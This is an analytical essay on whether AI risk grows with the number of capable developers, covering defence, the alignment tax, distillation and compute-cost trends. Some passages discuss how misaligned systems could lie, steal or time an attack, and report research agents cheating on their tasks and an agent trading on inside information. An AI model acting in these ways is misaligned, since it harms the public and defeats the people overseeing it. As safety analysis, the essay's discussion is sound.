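Some of these steps would work better than others against misaligned AI. Hiding contact details and restricting access work against any attacker, human or not. Threats of punishment deter people who deploy systems carelessly, but may not deter the systems themselves. Remedy fails if the harm is extinction or a permanent loss of control, because nobody would be able to repair it.

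The risk from each developer depends on how often it deploys a dangerously misaligned system and on the chance that such a deployment becomes a catastrophe. Safer training methods lower the first factor, but only for developers who use them. Adaptation lowers the second for every developer, including those who refuse to cooperate, so it is unusually valuable against the least careful ones.

Suppose that avoidance, defence and remedy each stop half of the attacks that reach them. Only an eighth of attacks then lead to catastrophe, which offsets three doublings of N. If N doubles every year, the risk returns to its original level after three years. A single round of hardening therefore offsets growth in N only temporarily, and meeting the break-even condition requires defences that keep improving for as long as N grows.

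### Whether defenders should have powerful AI too

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to earlier technologies that spread through society over decades. They want to put most of the effort into resilience, which means preparing to limit harm wherever it starts, rather than nonproliferation, which means limiting how many actors have powerful AI. If the world relies on keeping models scarce, a leaked model or a cheaper training method could leave it unprepared.

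Their best evidence comes from software security. For years, anyone could download automated tools that found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. However, Kapoor and Narayanan describe an early period when teenagers could bring down major websites. They also worry that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended. If a leading developer finds a flaw in a hospital's software, the hospital is still exposed until someone installs the fix.

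Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these defences would protect against misaligned systems as well as malicious people. They also think that companies would notice most misaligned systems early, because nobody would trust a system with large tasks if it ignored common sense in small ones. They consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk whose true probability might be zero.

But one of their recommendations could make things worse if they are wrong about that. They support open model releases, partly so that defenders everywhere have good tools, and acknowledge that doing so might make a superintelligent system harder to control. An open release raises N immediately, while defenders need time to adopt the new tools. So even if their optimism about defence is justified, it is safer to strengthen defences before a capability spreads than to hope that the spread will strengthen them.

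### What careful developers could do

Others who hold the protective view give the leading developers a more active role. They compare AI development to a race through a minefield, in which one explosion could kill all the runners. A careful developer may set off a mine itself if it goes too fast, but it lets a reckless one take the lead if it goes too slowly.

On this view, careful developers must together be strong enough to contain the careless ones. They could publish safety techniques that everyone can use, while protecting their own model weights from theft. They could demonstrate the dangers to sceptical rivals and help governments find and stop reckless projects. They could also use safe AI systems to fix security holes before dangerous systems exploit them. If safe systems were already common, a misaligned system would have more trouble making money or gaining allies.

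This programme is demanding because much of it costs money without bringing in customers, and because careful developers have to cooperate while they compete. Its appeal is that it doesn't depend on every developer being careful. With many developers, some would probably not make their systems safe even if doing so took only a tenth more effort.

### When the first developer settles the matter

A stronger claim is that one aligned system might be enough to protect against careless developers. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, the blogger Beren (2026) describes a strategy of racing to build the first AGI that can improve itself, in the hope that it improves too quickly for any rival to catch up. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to prevent anyone else from challenging it. The outcome would depend on whether that system was aligned, and not on how careful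 the other developers were.

On this view, the total risk need not grow with the number of developers. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe with its first powerful system. If twenty developers each take that risk independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 88%. If the first developer to finish either causes a catastrophe or prevents all later ones, the chance is 10%, however many developers follow.

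Protection doesn't have to be perfect to make a large difference. Say the first developer's system, if aligned, has a 90% chance of stopping all the others, and that if it fails the other nineteen all take their own 10% risks. The total chance of catastrophe is then about 18%:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.9^19) ≈ 0.18

With unlimited developers it would be 19%. So the number of developers makes no difference only if the first is certain to stop the rest, but a reliable protector still limits extra developers to adding a little harm.

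The danger then depends on which developer finishes first, and it may not be a typical one, because skipping safety tests saves time. If careful developers have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and careless ones a 50% chance, a 20% chance that a careless developer wins raises the total risk from 5% to 14%. More competitors can also push careful developers to hurry. N can therefore affect the risk by changing the winner's p, even if it no longer multiplies the risk.

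Nobody knows whether one system could get so far ahead. The claim depends on very fast self-improvement, or on leaders who are willing and able to stop everyone else by other means, which researchers call a "pivotal act". According to *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, another LessWrong essay, a pivotal act would be risky or bloody if AI progress were fairly gradual. But without one, AGI would spread to many owners, each with a reason to attack before the others did. Even if every system obeyed its owner perfectly, one vicious owner could then cause disaster.

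Some of the replies to *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* are more hopeful. One commenter points out that preventing rivals from taking over the world might be much easier than controlling it permanently. Another proposes that developers of aligned systems form an alliance and invite others to join. This would work best if a well-funded group could improve its AI faster than anyone acting alone. An alliance would also be less likely than a single protector to become a threat itself.

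### The advantages of an uncontrolled system

There is a general argument that aligned systems should win if they start with most of the world's resources. It depends on the premise that people with aligned systems can copy any strategy a misaligned system uses, which alignment researchers call the strategy-stealing assumption. If a misaligned system has 1% of the computers, money and land, and people with aligned systems have the other 99%, those people should end up with about 99% of the future.

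The researcher Steven Byrnes has argued against relying on good AI to stop bad AI. In the comments on his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Max Ra discusses a list of "asymmetric advantages" that out-of-control systems would have. They could steal, lie, and cause wars, blackouts and pandemics, and they would not have to coordinate many people with different aims. An aligned system can't use these strategies without ceasing to be aligned. It also has to obey laws and wait for human approval, and its makers may have limited its abilities to keep it safe.

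A system that doesn't need people or a working economy could also make threats that its opponents couldn't match. The 99-to-1 calculation assumes that both sides are competing for shares of the same future. If the smaller side is willing to poison the air, the larger side's extra wealth may not save it. Others can outcompete a careless developer's system that only seeks power, but their advantage gives them less protection against one that would accept destroying everything.

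Defenders do have advantages that this argument leaves out. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons why a misaligned system might attack before it is strong enough to win. It might expect its developer to replace it soon, pursue a smaller goal than world domination, or misjudge its chances. Early, clumsy attempts would give people warning and a chance to improve their defences. But a system that waited would give no such warning, and the more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one of their systems would wait.

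Narayanan and Kapoor add that defenders can look inside a system for signs of deception. This helps a company check its own models, but it helps much less with other developers' models, because a leading developer has no access to a model running privately on a careless developer's computers.

### Biology and other weak points

The protective view is weakest where attacking is much easier than defending. Hendrycks and colleagues give biology as one of their two main examples. A pathogen copies itself and can spread widely before doctors have a treatment, and many viruses still have no cure. Pilz and colleagues argue that even an excellent protein-prediction model may not easily find the cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

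Their other example is critical infrastructure, where operators often can't install fixes quickly. A power station may have to run without interruption, and some of its software may come from a company that no longer exists. Defenders also have to find every flaw, since an attacker needs only one that they missed.

In reply, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker who has designed a pathogen must still obtain materials, gain access to specialised equipment and carry out skilled laboratory work. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests, and governments can track dangerous materials. If these checks stop an attacker from making the virus, defenders don't need a vaccine that outpaces it. The checks should also hinder a misaligned AI system, which would need to buy the same materials and find people or machines to do the work.

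This reply is convincing as long as such obstacles remain, but it relies on many governments and companies all doing their part. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe the American government's record on resilience as underwhelming, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". As automated laboratories improve, an attacker may need less skill and fewer human helpers. Screening would then matter more, and fewer other obstacles would stop an attacker if it failed.

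Strong defenses in one area don't make up for weak ones in another. Barnett and Scher observe that faster progress on defensive technology could limit the harm from both misuse and loss of control if it works in every relevant area. If there are five ways to cause a catastrophe and defenders have an independent 90% chance of closing off each one, they have only a 59% chance of closing off all five.

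Misalignment can also undermine the plan. Pilz and colleagues note that leaders may be unable to use their most advanced models for defence if those models are hard to control. A cautious company could then only hold back, and Yudkowsky argues that this doesn't stop weaker actors from reaching the same capabilities later.

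## The view that safety spreads along with capability

Protecting the world from careless developers matters less if those developers become safer themselves. Some researchers expect this to happen even among developers with no particular interest in safety. Their case has four parts:

- Researchers publish their alignment methods, and applying them costs little compared with training a model.
- Customers prefer systems that do what they ask.
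- Developers who copy a stronger model's answers also copy some of its good behaviour.
- AI does a growing share of safety research, which makes that research cheaper.

If these effects are strong enough, p falls for latecomers as well as leaders, and the break-even condition could hold even while N grows quickly.

### Researchers who expect alignment to be easy

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made an early version of the case in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", where they estimated the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They argued that AI, "even superhuman AI, will remain much more controllable than humans". Developers can adjust a model's internal workings directly, choose everything it sees, and reset its memory to repeat an experiment exactly, none of which anyone can do to a person. Belrose and Pope also expected each generation of controllable AI to help control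 the next.

Byrnes (2023) objected in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that their reasoning applies mainly to systems like today's language models. An AI that keeps learning on the job could change after its developers test it. Belrose replied that developers can let a system learn during the tests and see what happens.

Language models have since made other researchers more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 news article, explains that it was once unclear how to teach human values to systems that learned by trial and error in simulations. Language models learn from human writing, so they pick up a good deal about those values before alignment training begins. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even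 assuming no further progress on alignment.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, goes further in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), concluding that "the tools we have now will probably suffice". One of his examples is an experiment in which an AI trading agent traded illegally on inside information when its managers put it under pressure. It almost never did so when its instructions strongly discouraged it.

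Jan Leike, who leads a team of alignment researchers at Anthropic, is more cautious, but he writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that "simple interventions are very effective", and that a modest amount of extra training data cut one kind of harmful behaviour in Anthropic's models to almost nothing. If the fixes are that simple, a latecomer could copy them.

### The alignment tax

Whether latecomers will use these methods depends partly on the extra cost of building the aligned version of a system, which researchers call the alignment tax. *Alignment tax*, a reference page on LessWrong, says that in the worst case, aligning a system removes all its usefulness, so people must choose between unaligned AI and none. It credits the researcher Paul Christiano with two approaches, making developers willing to accept the tax or reducing it.

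Leike divides the tax into three kinds in an earlier essay, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. An aligned system may perform worse, cost more to develop or take longer to reach customers. He measures lost performance by the extra computing power needed to make up for it. If an aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned version, the performance tax is 100%.

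His rough guess is that aligning InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it started from. Most of that cost didn't depend on the model's size, so aligning a model ten times larger would have taken similar effort. The work also got faster with practice. OpenAI took about nine months to align GPT-3, but could later produce a fairly good model within three.

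An invented example shows why the size of the tax matters. Twenty developers each spend $50 million on a system, and aligning it costs another $5 million, a tax of 10%. The most each developer will pay for alignment varies evenly across the group, from nothing to 50% of the system's cost. A 10% tax is therefore too high for a fifth of them, so four deploy unaligned systems. The number of developers and the cost of a system both double with each generation.

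| Generation | Developers | Cost of each system | Unaligned systems if the tax stays at $5 million | Unaligned systems if the tax stays at 10% | Unaligned systems if the tax starts at 10% and doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | $50 million | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 40 | $100 million | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 80 | $200 million | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 4 | 160 | $400 million | 4 | 32 | 160 |

If the tax is a fixed sum, it becomes a smaller share of the cost with each generation, and the share of developers who refuse to pay it falls just fast enough to offset the growth in the number of developers. If the tax stays at 10% of the cost, the number of unaligned systems grows as fast as the number of developers. If the tax grows with capability, nobody pays it by the fourth generation.

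A fixed alignment cost becomes a smaller share of the training cost when each generation spends more on training. But latecomers who rebuild an existing capability often spend less. If the cost of training a system drops from $50 million to $5 million and aligning it still costs $5 million, the alignment tax rises from 10% to 100%. To keep the tax from rising for latecomers, alignment has to get cheaper about as quickly as training does.

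### What customers reward

The tax can even be negative, because a model with no alignment training is often a poor product. It continues whatever text it receives, whether or not that helps the user. According to Leike, people who compared answers preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A developer who wants customers has to do at least this much alignment work.

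Customers don't reward every kind of safety, though. Leike's counterexample is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious restrictions that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Two competitors launched with fewer restrictions and won more users, although he notes that the products also differed in other ways. Since customers can easily switch between models, he thinks even a 10% loss of performance might be too much for a company to accept.

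Hidden misalignment is a more serious problem, because customers can reject systems only for faults they notice. Sam Marks, commenting on Byrnes's essay, worries that training a system to produce answers that look good to human evaluators will teach it to deceive them. Customers who choose whichever system looks best could also reward deception. Suppose that 90% of misaligned systems misbehave openly and customers reject them all. That would cut the risk tenfold, but customers couldn't tell the remaining misaligned systems from aligned ones, so their choices wouldn't lower p any further. Three or four doublings of N would then cancel the gain.

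Public policy could make customers and companies care about more than visible faults. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* compares AI to pollution and unsafe products, where governments made companies pay to protect the public. Public awareness could also turn safety into a selling point. The essay's example of regulation was a 2023 American executive order that was about to require some AI companies to test their models by attacking them. The next president revoked it in January 2025, so developers can't count on such rules lasting.

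Market pressure also works only on those who sell something. A person running a downloaded model at home has no customers to lose, and neither does a state building a system for its army. Both still want a system that obeys them, but they may never pay anyone to look for hidden faults.

### Whether a copy inherits good behaviour

Some latecomers train their models on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. They do this mainly to gain capability cheaply. If the stronger model's good behaviour carried over as well, even a developer who never thought about safety would get some of it.

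Researchers in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic found that a model trained only on number sequences from a "teacher" model with a preference for owls developed the same preference. Misaligned behaviour could spread the same way, but only when both models were built from the same starting model.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found that a model can pick up traits from another model's ordinary answers even when the two don't share a starting model. They made two versions of one teacher model, one more willing than the other to risk harming people to complete its task. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the questions that both had answered correctly. They trained three smaller student models, two of them from other companies, on these answers, which contained no harmful requests or refusals. They then gave the students scenarios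 in which they could reach a goal by risking harm to people. A student from the same company as the teacher avoided the harm 59% of the time after learning from the cautious version and 31% after learning from the other. For a student from another company, the rates were 52% with the cautious version and 28% with the other.

A developer who copies another model may also pick up its good or bad behavior without trying. The effect was weaker with another teacher model, and it almost disappeared for one student model. The teacher's attitude to harm also had no consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests.

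A model trained on another model's answers can end up copying it only superficially. In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* (2026), an experiment described on LessWrong, researchers trained a model from the Chinese company Alibaba on a thousand everyday answers from Anthropic's model Claude. The trained model called itself Claude in 40% of its replies to questions about its identity. But it still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China every time, while Claude called the island's status contested.

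Copying can also damage a model's existing safety training. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made student models more likely to comply with harmful requests. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that distilled models leaked less private information than models with ordinary instruction training, but produced stereotypes about twice as often on harmless prompts. The distilled models also refused 32% of harmless moral questions, while the others refused 0.5%.

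Developers also choose what to copy. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They mostly sought skills such as reasoning, coding and using software tools. Anthropic argued that the resulting models were "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to build weapons or attack computers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping this copying, but the experiments support its point about refusals.

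Those safeguards mainly prevent misuse. Misalignment depends more on whether the copy picks up the original's goals and attitudes, and Tang and Yen's results give the optimists some support on this point.

### AI that does safety research

AI could reduce the alignment tax for everyone by doing alignment research itself, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls "AI for AI safety". Leike reports that Claude already writes almost all of his team's research code.

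Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test on a problem that resembles supervising an AI smarter than its overseers. Researchers train a strong model on examples from a much weaker one and measure how much of its ability the strong model keeps. Scores range from 0%, where the strong model does no better than its teacher, to 100%, where it does as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers reached 23% after seven days. Nine copies of Claude reached 97% after five more days, for about $18,000.

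The winning method gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models. The agents also tried to cheat. On maths problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude agents ten known problems, including deception, flattery and unfounded claims. The agents found training methods that reduced all ten, and the improvements carried over to larger models and to tests the agents hadn't seen. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Anthropic pays its researchers $150 an hour. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, although the humans had at most eight hours and no chance to revise their work. Chen and colleagues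 caught and excluded cheating in 2.4% of the agents' runs.

The most important result for latecomers may be that the agents needed so little training data. About 2,400 examples brought an early version of a commercial Claude model close to the released version's scores on the ten problems. Published recipes for open-weight models use a hundred to a thousand times as many. If the alignment tax consisted entirely of research labour, and an hour of an agent's work were worth an hour of a person's, replacing people with agents would cut the tax about 37-fold. The tax would then stay about the same relative to the cost of training, even if that cost fell by a similar factor. The real saving would be smaller, because the experiments use computing power and people still have to check the results.

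These agents worked on problems that researchers can already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI agents could convince people that a dangerous system is safe without trying to deceive anyone, because their mistakes may be harder to spot than human ones. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people still play a pivotal role in AI-run research, especially in coming up with ideas, and that current research agents are not good enough at locating cheating.

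The tax may also jump once AI becomes much more capable than people. Leike says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", since they can read and understand what their models do. Evan Hubinger, his colleague at Anthropic, considers most current language models pretty well aligned, but titled his 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*.

Leike argues that people only need to build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do the rest of the work of aligning a superintelligence. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that such systems could do more research in a few months than the field has done so far, and could begin by building a slightly more capable successor that people can still trust.

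This plan works only if safety research gains more from AI than capability research does. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter on Byrnes's essay, points out that making all the runners in a race faster doesn't obviously help the one who is behind.

### Getting developers to use the methods

Even an easy method has no effect if developers don't use it. Byrnes assumes for the sake of argument that alignment has an easy technical solution, and he still thinks an AI takeover is likely. He expects some people to give a system strong goals of its own because they think this is the best way to make money or win a war. He expects others to trust a safeguard that doesn't work, or to just want to see what happens.

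Suppose a published method removes 90% of a developer's risk and 80% of developers use it. If all developers start with the same p, the average falls by 72%. A perfect method would lower it by only 80%, because the fifth of developers who don't use it would be as dangerous as before. Two or three doublings of N would cancel that reduction, and better methods couldn't restore it unless more developers used them.

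Developers also need to test whether a method has worked. Tang and Yen tried to repair their students with standard safety training, in which a model imitates good answers. One student's rate of avoiding harm fell from 46% to 3%, and its compliance with harmful requests rose from 21% to 60%. Another published method, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, raised the rate of avoiding harm to 52% and cut compliance with harmful requests to 7%. A developer that chose the first method and skipped the tests would have made its model much more dangerous while believing it was safer.

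Optimists can reply that many latecomers will start from a model that others have already aligned and tested, so even careless developers would get a fairly safe system without doing any safety work themselves. But further training can undo the alignment, and Leike warns that it would be "pretty easy" to make an evil version of Claude that is just as capable.

Monitoring a released system costs money for as long as it runs, and a developer that holds back a model for failing its tests loses sales. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but companies won't build it without regulation, according to Transformer. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks political will for international coordination and large investments in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. He describes the risk as "very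 elastic to how much people try". If he is right, careless developers will remain dangerous even when good methods are free, because they try least.

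## How fast the number of capable developers is growing

The number of careless developers will depend first on how hard it is to become a capable developer. An actor can train a powerful model from scratch, distil one from a stronger model's answers, adapt a model whose weights someone else has released, or steal the weights. Matching an old model gets cheaper every year, while building a new leading one gets more expensive. The number of capable developers therefore depends heavily on how much capability counts as dangerous.

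### What each route costs

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the final run to train GPT-4 from scratch cost $40 million, counting electricity and the share of the hardware's value that the run used up. Estimates based on public rental prices for chips are about twice as high on average, which helps explain why published figures for the same model differ. Buying the hardware outright cost about $800 million. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

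Developing a model costs more than its final training run. Experiments and failed attempts bring total computing to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues costed in detail, researchers' pay, including company shares, made up 29–49% of the total cost.

Distillation avoids much of this. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's costs and computing power, a developer can distil the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) of its output. At $8 per million tokens, roughly what OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1 in 2025, this output would cost $32,000.

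The student model has to be fairly strong, though. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 73% on a maths competition and the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 29%, compared with 80% for R1. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the computing needed for broadly similar ability by a factor of several, but less than ten. The reduction can be much bigger for a single skill. Distilled models needed at least a hundred times less computing to reach a given score on one maths test, but only several times less on a test of graduate-level science. Someone who wants one dangerous skill may therefore need much less computing than someone who wants a generally strong model.

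Adapting released weights is even cheaper, because somebody else has already paid for the training. Many Chinese laboratories began by building on Meta's Llama models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). The main expense is the hardware to run the model, and the models that a cheap machine can run keep improving. Puri's *Small models, big threats* (2026) examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri also simulated fraud and disinformation campaigns that used small models. Ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, had enough computing power for any of the campaigns.

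Those campaigns are misuse, and they need much less capability than an AI takeover would. The strongest open models are also much larger. GLM-5, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in February 2026, has 744 billion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would need about 370 gigabytes of memory, more than an ordinary computer has.

Stealing a model has no set price, but the thief must pay for the break-in and for chips to run the model. As frontier training gets more expensive, a successful theft saves more money, so theft becomes more attractive to anyone with good hackers. Unlike an open release, a theft adds only one capable actor unless the thief shares the file.

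### The falling cost of a fixed capability

The cost of training a model to a given level falls because chips improve and because developers need fewer calculations. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. It rose little until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as developers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips.

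Progress in software is faster but harder to measure. Published estimates of how much the computing needed for a fixed capability falls each year range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The estimate includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

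Multiplying the hardware and software gains gives a fall in the cost of training a given capability of about 15-fold a year, with a range from 3-fold to 75-fold. A capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $7 million next year at the central rate and $33 million at the slowest. The older image-recognition trends that Pilz and colleagues used imply a fall of about 3.6-fold a year, close to the bottom of this range.

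MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even faster estimate. It combines estimates of the computing used to train models with their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, it fits a line through the models that set a new low for the computing used to reach that level. The slope shows how much the required computing falls each year. The median across levels was a 16-fold yearly reduction, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. But individual levels gave anything from 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold, often from only a few models.

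In the comments on the LessWrong version of the post, one critic thought this spread showed that the method was unreliable. The critic also pointed out that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes a new model trained with little computing look more capable than it is. Newer models also do more of their reasoning while answering, so some of the computing has moved from training to use. Despite these doubts, the critic's forecast was fairly close to the post's: the critic predicted that the computing needed to match one 2025 DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold within a year, and the post's overall forecast was 20-fold.

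For someone who only runs a finished model, the price of using it matters more than the cost of training it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and software engineering. Running costs are therefore a weak and shrinking barrier.

### How much of the gain reaches small developers

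Some algorithms help only at large scale, so even a tenfold yearly saving in computing may not soon put frontier-style training within everyone's reach. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small language model, swapped its modern components for older ones, and measured how much more computing it needed to perform equally well.

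The modern components that Gundlach and colleagues tested reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold in total. From other research, they estimated that the methods they hadn't tested saved less than another tenfold. Together, these give a small developer a gain of under 100-fold instead of 22,000-fold.

Most of the rest came from two changes that bring larger gains as training runs grow. The larger change was the move from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In experiments, the transformer needed about 8 times less computing than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. The other change was a better rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data.

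A hundredfold gain over eleven years averages about 1.5-fold a year. Together with cheaper chips, that would make training about 2.3 times cheaper each year for a developer who stays at small scale, compared with 15 times in the central estimate above. The comparison is rough because the two estimates cover different years and use different methods, but it suggests that developers with only a few chips have gained far less from better algorithms than the headline rates imply.

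The gap may not be so wide. Gundlach and colleagues trained only small models, using at most about 10^18 calculations, and extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger. They also mostly left out improvements in training data. According to Epoch AI, those improvements may explain much of recent software progress, and small developers can benefit from them by training on text written by stronger models. An early example is DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of the ability of the larger model it learned from, with 3% of the training computing.

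Some algorithms help at any scale. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested several on small models and measured a combined saving in computing power of up to 3.5-fold. They also compared DeepSeek's V3 model, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with a Llama model that Meta trained for 30.8 million hours on better chips and that performed about as well or worse. DeepSeek's approach relied partly on a design that works best in very large models, so a hobbyist could not get the whole saving.

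Cheaper training from scratch mainly helps companies that can already pay for a large training run. Individuals and small groups gain more from distilling or downloading models, which requires someone else to have trained a strong model first.

### The rising cost of the frontier

Meanwhile, Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the most advanced models rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.0 to 2.9. They projected that the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard puts the increase at 3.5-fold a year. The computing used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and better chips offset only part of the increase. The cost of a frontier run rises tenfold in about two and a half years at the older rate and in less than two years at the newer one.

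The costs that outsiders have been able to estimate for individual models have grown more slowly. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database and finds that, as of July 2026, the record had risen only about tenfold since GPT-4, or about a doubling each year. The database covers only some models, so the true record may be higher.

A company that wants to compete at the frontier has to pay for much more than one training run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. These totals include the cost of serving customers.

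Spending by smaller developers gives an idea of how much money it takes to follow the leaders. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing for research and training at $4.1 billion. MiniMax spent $142 million in the first nine months of that year, and Zhipu $183 million in six months. Both sums are large for a start-up, but many big companies and most governments could afford them.

The performance effect helps explain why frontier AI development gets more expensive even as computation gets cheaper. Epoch AI argues that a very large training run becomes a better investment when it buys more capability. Spending on AI computing has risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved quickly. This pattern could change if extra capability no longer earned back its cost. As a share of the economy, American spending on computers rose until 2000, even as computers became cheaper,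 and then declined.

### Many models behind the frontier, few at it

Old capabilities are getting cheaper to develop and new ones more expensive, so the number of capable developers depends heavily on which capabilities are counted. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed fixed levels of training compute. The European Union's AI Act puts extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, about half the number used to train GPT-4.

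| Measure | Models in April 2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 calculations | About 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 (range 103–306) |
| Above 10^26 calculations | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 (range 45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | – | 14–16 new models a year (range 6–35) |

The number of models near the frontier stays steady because each one uses a large share of the world's training compute. If the largest run uses half of a year's training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale, while a share of 5% leaves room for twenty. Growth in the total supply doesn't change that limit as long as the largest run grows equally fast. In recent years the largest run has usually taken between 10% and 50%.

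The first row of the table implies that the number of models above 10^25 will grow about 1.6-fold a year. Another forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), puts the number above 10^26 at about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, or about 1.9-fold growth a year. Its alternative scenarios for 2027 range from 10 to 80 models.

Neither forecast measures N directly. One developer may release several models above a threshold, which inflates the count. But the thresholds are amounts of computing, and if better software lets 10^24 calculations do what once took 10^25, developers who never cross a threshold can match those who did. The number of developers who can reach a given capability should therefore grow faster than the number who use a given amount of computing.

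### Counting the developers

When OpenAI released GPT-4, it was the only organisation known to have used more than 10^25 calculations to train a model. By the end of 2023, Google and the American start-up Inflection had joined it. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 such models from 12 organisations. The nine newcomers were Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, the French company Mistral, the Saudi oil company Aramco, and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu. An increase from three to 12 in a year and a half is growth of about 2.5-fold a year, though a rate that starts from three organisations is not very reliable. Epoch AI also found 22 other models that might have crossed the threshold.

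Epoch AI's list of 12 developers leaves out DeepSeek, which reached a high level of performance with less computing. In *Red Lines*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) instead counts developers by what their models can do, and finds "at least seven" Chinese developers of systems with formidable abilities in coding, reasoning and carrying out tasks: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. Only Zhipu is on both lists, so together they contain 18 organisations. Amazon, which trains its own Nova models, makes 19.

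This combined list is a rough indicator. It mixes a count by computing power with a count by ability, and some of the 19 companies on it may no longer be trying to train leading models. Being on the list also doesn't mean a company could build a system capable of causing a catastrophe. But the list shows that the group of developers some way behind the frontier is already several times larger than the group at the front. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power of only five leaders (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI). At the end of 2025, each had the equivalent of between 600,000 and 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

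The leading group could even shrink. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that those five used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding faster than the industry. If the two started with a fifth of the total and their share grew by a third each year, they would have about 80% within five years. SpaceXAI has also rented one of its data centres to Anthropic.

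### From cheaper models to more builders

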